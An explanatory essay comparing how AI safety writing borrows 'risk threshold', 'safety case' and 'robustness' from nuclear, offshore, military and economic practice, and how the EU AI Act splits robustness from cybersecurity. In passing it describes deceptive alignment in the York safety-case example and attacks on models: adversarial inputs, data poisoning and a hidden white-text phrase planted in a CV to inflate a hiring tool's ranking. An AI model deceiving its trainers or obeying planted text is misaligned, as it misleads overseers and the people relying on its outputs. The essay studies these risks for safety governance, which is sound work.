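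Khlaaf and West warn that borrowed terms can mislead the officials responsible for military safety into approving systems with only "a veneer of safety". They name programmes that took the approach they criticise, including Task Force Lima, in which the US Department of Defense studied uses of generative AI. But they don't show that an official approved a particular system because they misunderstood "threshold" or "safety case", so the danger from the words is an inference. The lack of an agreed tolerance for harm is better documented, and it would remain even if companies used entirely new terms.

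The nuclear history also supports them less firmly than they suggest. They write that the first risk analyses, made during the Cold War, cemented thresholds that society accepted. But American regulators licensed reactors for decades without saying how much risk was acceptable. The regulators had no method for calculating the probabilities of severe accidents, so they assumed certain ones and required designs that could withstand them. A method for common American reactors became available only in 1975, and the Commission began a project to set an explicit goal in 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island.

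Technologists made proposals as well as supplying measurements. The Commission's own advisory committee of reactor experts gave it the first detailed proposal. An industry association offered another, and Starr, who worked for the power industry's research institute, proposed an acceptable death rate. He argued that utilities had a strong financial motive for safety, because an accident that threatened the public would usually destroy an expensive plant first. The government would still have to require protections that save people but not the plant, such as a remote site.

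The nuclear case does support the claim about who made the final choice. The Commission held two workshops with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, published a draft for comment and revised it before adopting its goals. AI companies that write their own thresholds face no equivalent procedure. Under the Seoul commitments, they only had to take advice from governments and others "as appropriate".

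### Using risk thresholds before the estimates are reliable

Koessler and colleagues, writing a year before Khlaaf and West, also think the choice belongs to the public, and they consider regulators the most legitimate body to define risk thresholds. They agree that capability thresholds need to be based on tolerated harm. But they think estimates of the risk from AI are too unreliable for a company to let them determine a release. They recommend that companies define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

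A risk model links the two by tracing the steps from a model's ability to an injury. The arithmetic can be the same as for the valve. Suppose that ten people a year seriously try to use a model to make a biological weapon, and that one in a hundred would succeed with its help if there were no safeguards. That gives 0.1 attacks a year. If society tolerates 5 × 10^-5 attacks a year, the safeguards can fail on at most one attempt in 2,000. The company could then set its capability threshold at the level of ability where this danger begins, and require safeguards that keep failures within that limit.

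Nobody knows whether one in a hundred is the right figure. If the true figure is one in ten, there would be one attack a year without safeguards, and the safeguards could be allowed to fail on only one attempt in 20,000. That error in the first estimate is easy to make, and it moves the requirement from the SIL 3 band to the SIL 4 band. The plant's engineers can count how often the pressure rose in the past, but there are few biological attacks to count. People may also search for weaknesses in a model's safeguards, which doesn't happen with the tank's valve. Someone who finds a way around the safeguards can use it again or publish it, so one failure in 2,000 attempts may be followed by many more.

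Koessler and colleagues still think that setting a tolerable level of risk is worthwhile. A limit chosen in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has an expensive model ready to sell, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. A common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets the company compare dangers. Otherwise, it might spend heavily on preventing cyberattacks while accepting a much greater risk from biological weapons, just because different teams wrote the two capability thresholds. And if a regulator sets the tolerable risk without prescribing particular safeguards, companies can adopt better ones as they appear.

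Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. A company that wants to release a model could estimate the risk at one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, and its existing safeguards might then pass. Whoever sets the limit must also weigh the model's benefits, the cost of safeguards and the uncertainty, and people disagree about all three. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues would treat the estimate as one consideration among several, and give it more weight if the methods improve.

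The Nuclear Regulatory Commission worked in a similar way with much better data. In its 1982 draft policy, it told staff that numerical guidelines should aid professional judgement, not replace it. Because experts could not predict an accident's consequences with much confidence, the Commission also proposed a limit on an earlier event they could estimate better, a large-scale core melt. Each reactor's chance of one was normally to stay below one in 10,000 per year.

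The precedent gives some support to capability thresholds, because a core melt stands in for harm as a dangerous ability does in an AI company's framework. But the Commission also specified a frequency for core melts and published the level of public risk it would tolerate. An outsider could therefore ask whether one melt in 10,000 years was strict enough to protect people living nearby. To ask the same of an AI company, the outsider would need to know what level of risk its capability thresholds are supposed to prevent.

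## Safety case: an argument built over a system's life or a report before release

Before a company can run an oil platform in British waters, it has to give a regulator a safety case, which is what engineers call an explanation of why the platform is safe enough. The Ministry of Defence, which uses safety cases for military equipment, defines one as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Since 2024, AI researchers have proposed safety cases for frontier models under nearly the same definition. The main difference is that engineers expect the argument to continue from the system's design until it is scrapped, while most of the AI work concerns a company's decision whether to release a model.

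### From nuclear licences to oil platforms

The British nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases formally, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper by Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York that compares safety cases in engineering and AI. Under the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, only a corporate body could hold a licence for a nuclear site, and it could not transfer the licence, so the government could hold one organisation responsible for each site.

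The practice spread after July 1988, when explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators submit safety cases to a regulator, and the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations made this a legal duty in 1992. The railway, healthcare and high-rise building sectors now use safety cases too.

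A safety case regime sets a goal and lets the operator choose how to meet it. The operator has to show, for example, that the crew can escape a fire, whereas a prescriptive rule might require a fire door every twenty metres. The regulator then decides whether the operator's argument is convincing.

Because the argument can fill hundreds of pages, engineers often draw it as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a rectangle contains a claim, a parallelogram shows how the engineers divide it into smaller claims, and a circle refers to evidence such as a test report. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in GSN. A similar notation is called Claims, Arguments, Evidence.

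### A small case for a prescription reader

Suppose a chain of pharmacies plans to use an AI model to read prescriptions and enter the drug and the dose. A pharmacist compares each entry with the original before handing over the medicine. The model sometimes misplaces a decimal point, which could give a patient ten times the right dose. The company decides to tolerate at most one such overdose in a million prescriptions. Its safety case could start like this:

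| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | In these pharmacies, at most one prescription in 1,000,000 leads to a tenfold overdose |
| Argument | An overdose reaches a patient only if the model makes the error and the pharmacist misses it, so the company can multiply the two rates |
| First supporting claim | The model makes this error in at most one prescription in 10,000 |
| Evidence | Four errors in a test on 100,000 of the chain's own prescriptions |
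| Second supporting claim | Pharmacists miss at most one in 100 of these errors |
| Evidence | A trial in which the company planted 1,000 errors and pharmacists missed four |

The calculation is 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000. Both tests gave better results than the claims require. The company needs that margin because, with only four failures in each test, the true rates could easily be twice the measured rates.

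Suppose the company leaves out the argument and attaches the first test report directly to the main claim. Four errors in 100,000 prescriptions is forty in a million, or forty times the tolerated rate, so the evidence appears to contradict the claim. A reader may guess that the pharmacists catch enough of these errors to meet the tolerated rate, but nobody has to check that assumption unless it is written down.

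The argument also depends on pharmacists staying as alert as they were in the trial, which neither test covers. If they come to trust the model and miss one error in five, the rate could reach one overdose in 50,000 prescriptions (1/10,000 × 1/5), which is twenty times the limit, even though the model is no worse.

Writing down the assumption lets the company act on it throughout the product's life. During design, the engineers can make the software reject any dose above the maximum for the patient's age. After launch, managers can keep planting errors to see whether pharmacists still catch them, and repeat the first test whenever the developer updates the model. A report written the week before launch could contain the same table, but it would become less reliable as the pharmacists' habits changed.

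Feakins and colleagues found that a published AI safety case template gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument for why that evidence is enough.

### Nimrod and "paper safety"

Engineers have also written bad safety cases. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all fourteen people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400°C, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

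RAF Nimrod XV230 already had a safety case when fire destroyed it. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up the safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry into the loss, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", in an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *The Nimrod Review*. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", according to the summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft was in both groups.

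In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety" in which consultants wrote long documents about aircraft they might never have seen. Hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base knew its safety case existed. Writers gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and they set out to argue that the aircraft was safe when they should have looked for reasons it might not be. He had seen GSN diagrams several yards long, and warned that people find false comfort in complexity.

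The Nimrod dated from the 1960s, so the people who wrote its safety case were justifying a design they could hardly change. Haddon-Cave agreed with two York specialists, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that it is counterproductive to reconstruct a safety case that engineers should have written during development.

He still considered safety cases invaluable. He recommended that the armed forces keep them but make them shorter and write them in-house, with help from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", because he thought the old name encouraged authors to assume safety. He proposed defining them as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable).

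The ministry accepted most of this, at least in principle. It accepted the new definition for aircraft but kept the old name. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* records its reply that "name changes will add confusion" and that it could achieve the same aim without a new name. This is a written answer from an official body on whether a word was making people less careful. It is harder to establish whether the answer was right. The auditors found that front-line staff were increasingly involved in safety cases, but they did not examine in detail whether the documents had become shorter.

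Similar complaints continue in the industry where safety cases began. A British government taskforce published the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that November. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the review recommended returning safety cases to "duty-holders' use" after they had become a paper exercise for regulatory approval. Sujan and colleagues (2016) also cite studies that found little evidence that safety cases help regulators oversee an industry. AI researchers have therefore borrowed a well-established method whose benefits are still uncertain.

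### How the term reached AI

By early 2024, several proposals asked AI developers to show that their models were safe but did not specify what developers had to show. A California bill, for example, called for a "positive safety determination". *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) tried to fill this gap with a method it described as used in six British industries.

As well as borrowing the name, they modelled their procedure on traditional methods such as failure modes and effects analysis. In the last step, they look for failures that arise when several AI systems interact. They drew their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and adopted a table from aviation that sets a lower acceptable probability for more severe outcomes.

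"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" defines a safety case more narrowly than the Ministry of Defence does. It covers only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The developer has to argue that the probability of causing one during a "deployment window" is below a limit, for example 0.1%. The length of the window matters because a limit of 0.1% a month allows a risk over a year of up to 1 − 0.999^12, or about 1.2%, which is roughly twelve times what a limit of 0.1% a year allows.

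Clymer and colleagues compare the possible arguments in an AI safety case to reasons to believe a man won't steal a diamond. He may be an infant (inability), in jail (control) or honest (trustworthiness), or the head of a security firm may vouch for the diamond's safety (deference). For AI, deference means relying on the judgement of a trusted AI adviser.

Nobody can safely test whether a model will build a biological weapon, so an inability argument depends on substitute tasks, such as answering questions about weapon development. Testers also train the model on human demonstrations of these tasks, in case it has abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. They leave a safety margin because users may later find better ways to use the model. Clymer and colleagues expected these arguments to stop working as models improved, since a system that could automate half of all intellectual work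 would probably have some dangerous abilities.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explained how safety cases would fit with the frontier safety frameworks that companies already had. A framework is a policy for the whole company, while a safety case assesses one system, usually before a major decision. A developer could use the case to show how it had followed its framework, including the parts that call for judgement. The paper also cited precedents, including nuclear power and aviation.

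The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) started a research programme on safety cases in 2024, and its researchers later published sketches and templates. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mentioned safety cases in their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) recommended them to policymakers, noting that developers in fields such as aviation have to show that a product stays below a regulator's maximum level of risk. This requirement is hard to apply to frontier AI because no regulator has set such a level for it.

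### The York comparison

Feakins and colleagues list thirteen works on AI safety cases, including the Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks, and compare them with the engineering literature. They call the AI version "alignment safety cases". They note that none of the thirteen had gone through formal peer review.

AI researchers recommend safety cases because other industries have used them. The York critics' central argument is that this reason disappears if the researchers don't transfer any of the relevant techniques, and that the researchers should then find another name for evidence presented at release. This is a fair test, but Clymer and colleagues did transfer some techniques, such as GSN, so the York argument can't show that the precedent is irrelevant. It better supports a more modest complaint, that the AI researchers left out something essential.

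On this view, they left out most of the system's life. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers have used safety cases for six decades in developing, deploying, maintaining and decommissioning systems. Clymer and colleagues, by contrast, "specifically focus on deployment decisions", although they suggest that developers could adapt their framework to training decisions.

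Feakins and colleagues illustrate the difference with aircraft. Engineers test how an aircraft withstands bird strikes, but the test is only one step in the argument that the aircraft is safe. They consider it safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, not just because a test flight ended without a crash. For an AI model, such decisions might include removing information about weapons from the training data. Managers might also consider, before building a new type of model, whether its reasoning would be too hard for people to follow.

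The York researchers also object to dividing a safety case into separate stages. Hilton and colleagues at AISI discuss a "pretraining safety case", which would cover the first and largest stage of training, but the York researchers argue that the stages depend on each other. Suppose the pretraining team doesn't remove instructions for growing viruses from the data because it expects later safeguards to block dangerous answers. If the safeguards team assumes that the data contains no such instructions, each team's case can look sound while the model remains dangerous.

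A weaker objection concerns the proposal by Clymer and colleagues that regulators turn parts of safety cases into "hard standards", meaning clear-cut requirements. Feakins and colleagues argue that this conflicts with the purpose of a safety case, which should change as engineers learn more. But Clymer and colleagues would keep the safety case as the justification for each standard, and would have auditors monitor systems after release and revoke approval if the argument stopped holding. The two groups are also closer on this point than they seem, since Feakins and colleagues themselves think that industry standards modelled on safety integrity levels could help AI developers.

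The York paper includes an example case in GSN with the top claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The case divides this claim between two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims, and the model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the case sets out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and cites published research as evidence. The case also separates these stages but keeps them in one argument, so a reviewer can see whether one team is relying on another.

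In the paper's weapons example, developers can't remove every relevant fact from the training data, so they train the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Some requests still succeed, so they add deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before answering. A named person or organisation then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. That decision also has to cover side effects, since human feedback can make a model more likely to flatter its users.

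This structure is more complete than a list of tests, but it isn't yet a safety case as the Ministry of Defence defines it. The example concerns frontier systems in general, and its evidence comes from separate research projects, so no developer could use it as it stands. The pharmacy's case is much simpler, but it specifies a setting and a tolerated rate of harm, and an outsider can check the calculation.

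### Risk cases and a disputed reading

Feakins and colleagues give two examples of AI work that they think went wrong because people misunderstood safety cases, but neither example is as strong as they suggest.

Clymer and colleagues recommended that regulators read a "risk case" alongside each safety case. Outside experts would write it to show how the system could fail, and the regulator would consider both documents before deciding. The idea appeared in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) and again in the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence had reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that these were meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them.

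Haddon-Cave did intend a replacement, as Clymer and colleagues reported, but they used its name for a different proposal. According to the MAA External Audit Panel, the ministry rejected only the new name and accepted most of what Haddon-Cave wanted the documents to contain. Its decision did not concern a rival document by outside experts, so it is not evidence against one.

The shared phrase seems to have misled the critics more than the people they criticised. Clymer and colleagues could have made the same recommendation in a document called a "counter-case", and the objection about the ministry would probably never have come up.

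A second document, written by an outside team, could catch problems that the safety case misses. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people who write safety cases tend to look for evidence that the system is safe and overlook the rest. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) repeats this criticism and adds that a safety case isn't meant to map every way a system could fail, so it can't replace a separate analysis of possible failures. In the pharmacy example, an outside team might notice that the test included very few prescriptions for babies. Regulators would still need enough expertise to judge between the two documents, and the outside teams would need funding, which Clymer and colleagues suggest regulators provide.

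The second example, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), calls for companies to test each model both with and without its safeguards. In the paper's tests, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered about 70–75% of a set of dangerous chemistry questions correctly, but o1 complied with only 10–15% of the dangerous requests and GPT-4o with about half. A test of knowledge alone would have made the two models look equally dangerous.

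Feakins and colleagues accuse Bowen and colleagues of misrepresenting the ministry's 1997 standard by claiming that developers need only confirm one convincing safety case, after which "testing can stop". Bowen's paper does contain those words, but they describe an opposing view. Bowen and colleagues answer that tests should support safety cases and also help companies plan for more capable models. They cite the standard only for its definition of a safety case.

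The York researchers are right that no safety engineer would stop testing at that point. Bowen and colleagues could have said so, and may not have because the AI literature concentrates so much on release. But they wanted more testing, so any misunderstanding didn't lead them to recommend less. The borrowed terms caused confusion between researchers, but there is no evidence in the record that either confusion led a developer or regulator to make a worse decision.

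### Early sketches and models without a fixed setting

One reply to the York criticism is that the AI work is openly unfinished. AISI said that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time, because the science was too immature. It published sketches to find out what was missing. Feakins and colleagues accept that the field is new, but think it is developing in the wrong direction.

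Some of the AI researchers also consider stages before or after release. AISI's definition covers a "training or deployment context", and the institute expects evidence about how the company is organised as well as how the model performs. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues and Hilton and colleagues discuss earlier stages, but find the discussion too brief. Clymer and colleagues discuss monitoring after release at some length but say much less about the design stage, when engineers can still remove a hazard cheaply.

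A more difficult problem is that general-purpose models have no single "given application". The prescription reader does one job in pharmacies, where a pharmacist checks each result. The model inside it may also write software for a bank and answer a student's questions about viruses. Nobody can list all these uses in advance, and in most of them no professional checks each result.

Clymer and colleagues offer two ways to deal with this. A developer can define the whole arrangement of models, software and human reviewers, then justify its assumptions about the setting, for instance that nobody will steal the model. This approach fails if the developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then run the model without the reviewers. Or the developer can argue that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. This argument doesn't require a description of the setting,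 but it works only while the model lacks dangerous abilities.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) partly supports both sides. It finds that most AI risk management standards were designed for narrow systems, and that scientists haven't reached a stable consensus on frontier models. It also finds that developers' new practices often conflict with established risk management and may undermine it.

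Without a fixed setting, a developer may be unable to estimate how often its model will harm people across millions of different uses. It has less excuse for omitting what it removed from the training data, which safeguards it considered and who accepted the remaining risk, because it can record all of this without knowing who will use the model. The pharmacy chain would need some of these records for its own safety case, along with a warning whenever the developer changed the model.

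### What developers publish

Developers mostly publish safety frameworks and system cards, which report a model's abilities, test results and safeguards. In March 2025 Bowen and colleagues found large differences between them. OpenAI compared o1's performance with and without safeguards in some detail. Meta's public report on whether Llama 3.1 could help people make weapons of mass destruction amounted to one sentence: "We have not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety tests.

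Meta's sentence makes a claim without evidence or argument. OpenAI's comparison provides evidence, but it becomes a safety case only if the company also explains why the results show that the risk will stay below a stated limit in the setting where people will use the model.

Later in 2025, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5 and Anthropic published one for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Feakins and colleagues cite both as documents that describe risks and what the company did about them. They compare such documents to an engineer's hazard log, a running list of hazards and the action taken on each. A hazard log is a useful part of a safety case, but it doesn't contain the overall argument. To meet Clymer and colleagues' definition, a system card would also need a deployment window, a limit on the probability of catastrophe and reasons to believe the model stays below that limit. To meet the engineers'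 definition, it would have to cover the model's design and remain in use after release.

It has probably become harder to argue that a model is safe because it is unable to cause a catastrophe. Three developers had applied stronger safeguards to their models by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). A company that needs such safeguards to prevent a catastrophe also has to argue that they work and will keep working while people try to defeat them.

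An AI company may have a fuller safety case that it doesn't publish. If an internal body reviews it, as Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework provides, the company is judging its own argument. An offshore operator in Britain, by contrast, can't run a platform until the regulator accepts its safety case. *Safety Cases Explained* describes the usual AI practice as a set of tests before release, after which the company could still release the model if the results were bad.

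## Robustness: which property survives which disturbance

An AI hiring tool could pass one specialist's test for robustness and fail two others. A statistician would check whether a few absurd entries in the training data could change the tool's rankings. A machine-learning researcher would try to move an applicant up the list by rewording a CV. The seller's lawyer, who has to apply the EU's AI Act, would ask what happens when a scanned page arrives blurred.

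In each field, something is robust if it keeps a property despite a disturbance. A claim of robustness is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the property, the disturbance and the strength of the guarantee.

| Field | Property that survives | Disturbance | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | An estimate close to what most of the data support | A minority of wrong data | Proof, up to a stated share of bad data |
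| Control engineering | Stability | Any error in the engineer's model within a stated bound | Proof for every case within the bound |
| Economics (findings) | A result | Changes in how the economist sets up the analysis | None beyond the versions tried |
| Economics (decisions) | A tolerable outcome | A model that is wrong by a limited amount | The best worst case among the models considered |
| Machine learning (attacks) | Correct outputs | Small changes that someone makes to cause an error | Usually a failure rate under the attacks tried, occasionally a proof |
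| Machine learning (changed data) | Accuracy | Data unlike the training data | A measurement on the chosen test data |

### Outliers, echoes and doubtful models

The mean and the median (the middle value) of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are both 3. If a clerk types 5.00 without the decimal point, the last number becomes 500. The mean rises to 510 ÷ 5 = 102, while the median stays at 3.

Statisticians measure an estimate's robustness to corrupted data by its breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone must replace to move the estimate as far as they like. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the breakdown point is one in five for the mean and three in five for the median. Changing the 4 and 5 to 500 leaves the median at 3, but changing the 3 to 500 as well raises the median to 500. In large samples, the breakdown point approaches zero for the mean and one half for the median.

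Peter Huber, whose 1964 paper *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* laid much of the groundwork for robust statistics, called a procedure robust if small departures from its assumptions barely affect it. He supposed that most measurements follow the usual bell curve but that a small share could come from any other source, and looked for the estimate with the smallest worst-case variance. His solution treats values near the centre as the mean does and limits the pull of distant ones. Limiting that pull reduces precision when all the data follow the bell curve. The median, for example, then needs about 57% more observations than the mean to be equally precise.

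The breakdown point doesn't depend on how the 500 got into the data. The 500 distorts the mean by the same amount whether a clerk entered it by mistake or a rival entered it on purpose.

Control engineers want a system to stay stable even when their model of it is slightly wrong. Suppose an amplifier in a hall makes every sound four times as strong, and the hall returns at most 20% of the loudspeaker's output to the microphone. Each trip round the loop multiplies the sound by at most 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so every echo is weaker than the one before, and the first sound and its echoes add up to at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 times the first sound. If the hall returned 30%, the factor would be 1.2 and the loudspeaker could howl.

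The small-gain theorem, which George Zames published in 1966, generalises this. If G is the known part of a loop, Δ is the uncertain part, and each is stable on its own, the loop is stable whenever

γ(G) × γ(Δ) < 1

where γ, the gain, is the largest factor by which a part can amplify a signal. The engineer doesn't need to know the hall, since any hall that returns less than 25% will do. The theorem promises nothing about other halls, and it covers only stability. Speech could still be impossible to understand.

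Economists use "robust" in two ways. In the first, an empirical result is robust if it holds when the specification changes, for example when the study uses different control variables or a different period. If a training course seems to raise wages by 5%, and the estimate stays between 4% and 6% in a dozen variants, readers will trust it more, although the author chose which variants to include.

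Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent use robustness for decisions by someone who doubts their own model. They took the method from control engineering, and set it out in their book *Robustness* (2008). One version of the problem is

max over a of min over q of E_q[u(a)], for all q with D(q, p) ≤ η

Here a is the action, u(a) its payoff, p the model the decision-maker trusts and q an alternative. D, the relative entropy, measures how easily q and p can be told apart using data, and η limits how far q may be from p.

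Suppose a central bank's model gives a 10% chance of recession, but η allows for anything up to 30%. A bold policy is worth 10 in normal times and −20 in a recession, while a cautious one is worth 5 in normal times and 0 in a recession. At 10%, the bold policy has the higher expected value, 7 against 4.5. At 30%, the cautious one does, 3.5 against 1, so a bank that follows Hansen and Sargent chooses the cautious policy. Economists adopted the word "robust" together with its mathematics, whereas AI companies borrowed some terms from safety engineering without the mathematics behind them.

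### Bad luck and bad intentions

Machine-learning researchers took over the worst-case approach for adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. Aleksander Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), trained models on this objective:

min over θ of E_(x,y) [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is the input, y is the right answer, θ is the model's adjustable numbers, and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. An imaginary attacker makes the most damaging change δ to x that is no larger than ε, and the developer then adjusts θ to minimize the average penalty after the attack. In practice a computer searches for δ and may miss the worst one, so a good test result is usually weaker evidence than a control engineer's proof.

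A simple scoring rule shows why random errors are a poor substitute for attacks in robustness tests. Suppose the hiring tool adds up 100 features of a CV, each with a weight of 0.1, and accepts applicants who score above zero. One applicant scores 1. If errors raise or lower every feature by 0.2 at random, each error moves her score by 0.02 and most of them cancel out. The typical total shift is 0.02 × √100 = 0.2, so she is rejected about three times in ten million. An attacker who changes every feature by the same 0.2, but always in the direction that lowers her score, reduces it by 0.02 × 100 = 2, and she is rejected.

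Researchers also call a model robust if it stays accurate on data unlike its training data, with no opponent involved. In a draft standard on testing neural networks, ISO/IEC (2025) give the example of a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany and then used by Austrians. They also count a change in the mix of speakers. If a system works better for one sex than the other, its overall accuracy will change when the share of men among the speakers rises from half to 80%.

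These lines of research are fairly separate. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, found mainly by searching for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The largest group dealt with noise and outliers. Adversarial attacks formed a separate cluster, as did the safe control of agents in uncertain environments. Specialists know which problem they are working on, but an outsider can't tell from the word "robust" alone.

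### How Article 15 divides the word

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but it doesn't define robustness. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the systems' use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. It names adversarial examples and data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data. Much published research on robustness therefore addresses what the Act treats as cybersecurity.

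*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets Article 15 as requiring two kinds of resilience against disruptions to a system's performance. On this reading, robustness concerns unintentional causes and cybersecurity concerns attacks. A researcher would call the first non-adversarial robustness and the second, for the most part, adversarial robustness.

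The table applies this reading to the hiring tool.

| What happens | Researchers' usual term | Heading in Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty scanner blurs the CVs | Robustness to noise | Robustness |
| Austrian applicants write "Matura" where Germans write "Abitur" for the school-leaving exam | Robustness to changed data | Robustness, probably |
| An applicant uses software to find the wording that fools the tool | Adversarial robustness | Cybersecurity |
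| A competitor slips false records into the training data | Robustness to data poisoning | Cybersecurity |
| The tool keeps learning from its own selections and becomes more biased | Bias from a feedback loop | Robustness |

Legal robustness leaves out attacks, but it also includes a problem that most researchers would discuss as bias. As the last row shows, paragraph 4 covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), which extracts a list of risks from the Act, likewise assigns self-reinforcing bias to paragraph 4 and model poisoning, the manipulation of a model or its components, to paragraph 5.

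Nolte and colleagues also find that the division conflicts with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines a cyber threat as any potential circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt network and information systems. That would include accidents, such as a burst pipe above a server room. A security specialist who knows the older law might therefore classify accidents under cybersecurity, while a machine-learning researcher classifies attacks under robustness.

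Recital 27 in the AI Act's preamble uses one term, "technical robustness and safety", for both problems that arise by themselves and attempts by third parties to misuse a system. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), a framework for checking compliance, uses the same broad heading for component failures, drifting data and adversarial attacks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes robustness in Article 15 more narrowly, as the ability to keep working when people deliberately try to subvert a system's safeguards. Its footnotes cite Nolte and colleagues and explain that the passage deals only with adversarial robustness, so this looks like deliberate shorthand rather than a misreading.

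The choice of heading has some legal consequences. Paragraph 4 requires as much resilience as possible, while paragraph 5 requires solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. The Commission's original draft did not include "as possible" in either paragraph. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes the draft as requiring systems to "be resilient as regards errors, faults or inconsistencies". A provider could read the added words as limiting the duty to what is technically feasible, while an authority could read them as requiring every feasible measure.

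The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's general law on the cybersecurity of digital products. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 77*, if a high-risk AI system meets that law's essential requirements, its provider can use this to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity duty. This is "without prejudice to" the requirements on robustness and accuracy, so even if the hiring tool meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, its provider still has to show how the tool copes with blurred scans.

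Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure, but it doesn't mention robustness.

There is a reasonable case for separating deliberate disturbances from accidental ones. Unlike a scanner, an attacker studies the tool's defences and tries again, so protection against attacks needs people who watch for them and respond. Companies already have security staff for that. The drawback is that the input doesn't show whether a disturbance was deliberate. Suppose a tool ranks a CV too high because it contains the words "excellent candidate" in white type on a white background. The applicant may have planted the words, or a website's template may have left them there. The tool makes the same mistake in either case, and the engineers may correct it in the same way.

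### Standards from different working groups

CEN and CENELEC gave the two duties to different working groups of their joint committee. Group 4, which covers foundational and societal aspects, handles robustness, and Group 5 handles cybersecurity. The Joint Research Centre recommended in its 2024 brief that standards on the two subjects be "tightly coordinated" and refer to each other.

Group 5 has produced a full draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, which went to public enquiry in May 2026 and has a planned publication date of January 2027. It supports paragraph 5 only. The provider of the hiring tool would start by describing the tool's setting and listing what needs protection, the weaknesses an attacker could use and the likely threats. It would then choose measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of problem:

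- data poisoning
- model poisoning
- adversarial attacks
- attacks on confidentiality, such as extracting personal data from the model
- flaws in the model itself

The draft also sets requirements for acceptance criteria and for testing, including assumptions about how much the attacker knows. Those assumptions can determine the result, since someone with a copy of the model can search for damaging inputs far more efficiently than an applicant who sees only a rejection letter. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation. CEN-CENELEC state that the measures do not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

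The CEN-CENELEC draft includes the AI Act's definition of risk and also defines cybersecurity risk as potential loss or disruption from an incident, with a note that mentions harm to an organisation. A provider who uses the draft will have to check which meaning of "risk" a clause requires.

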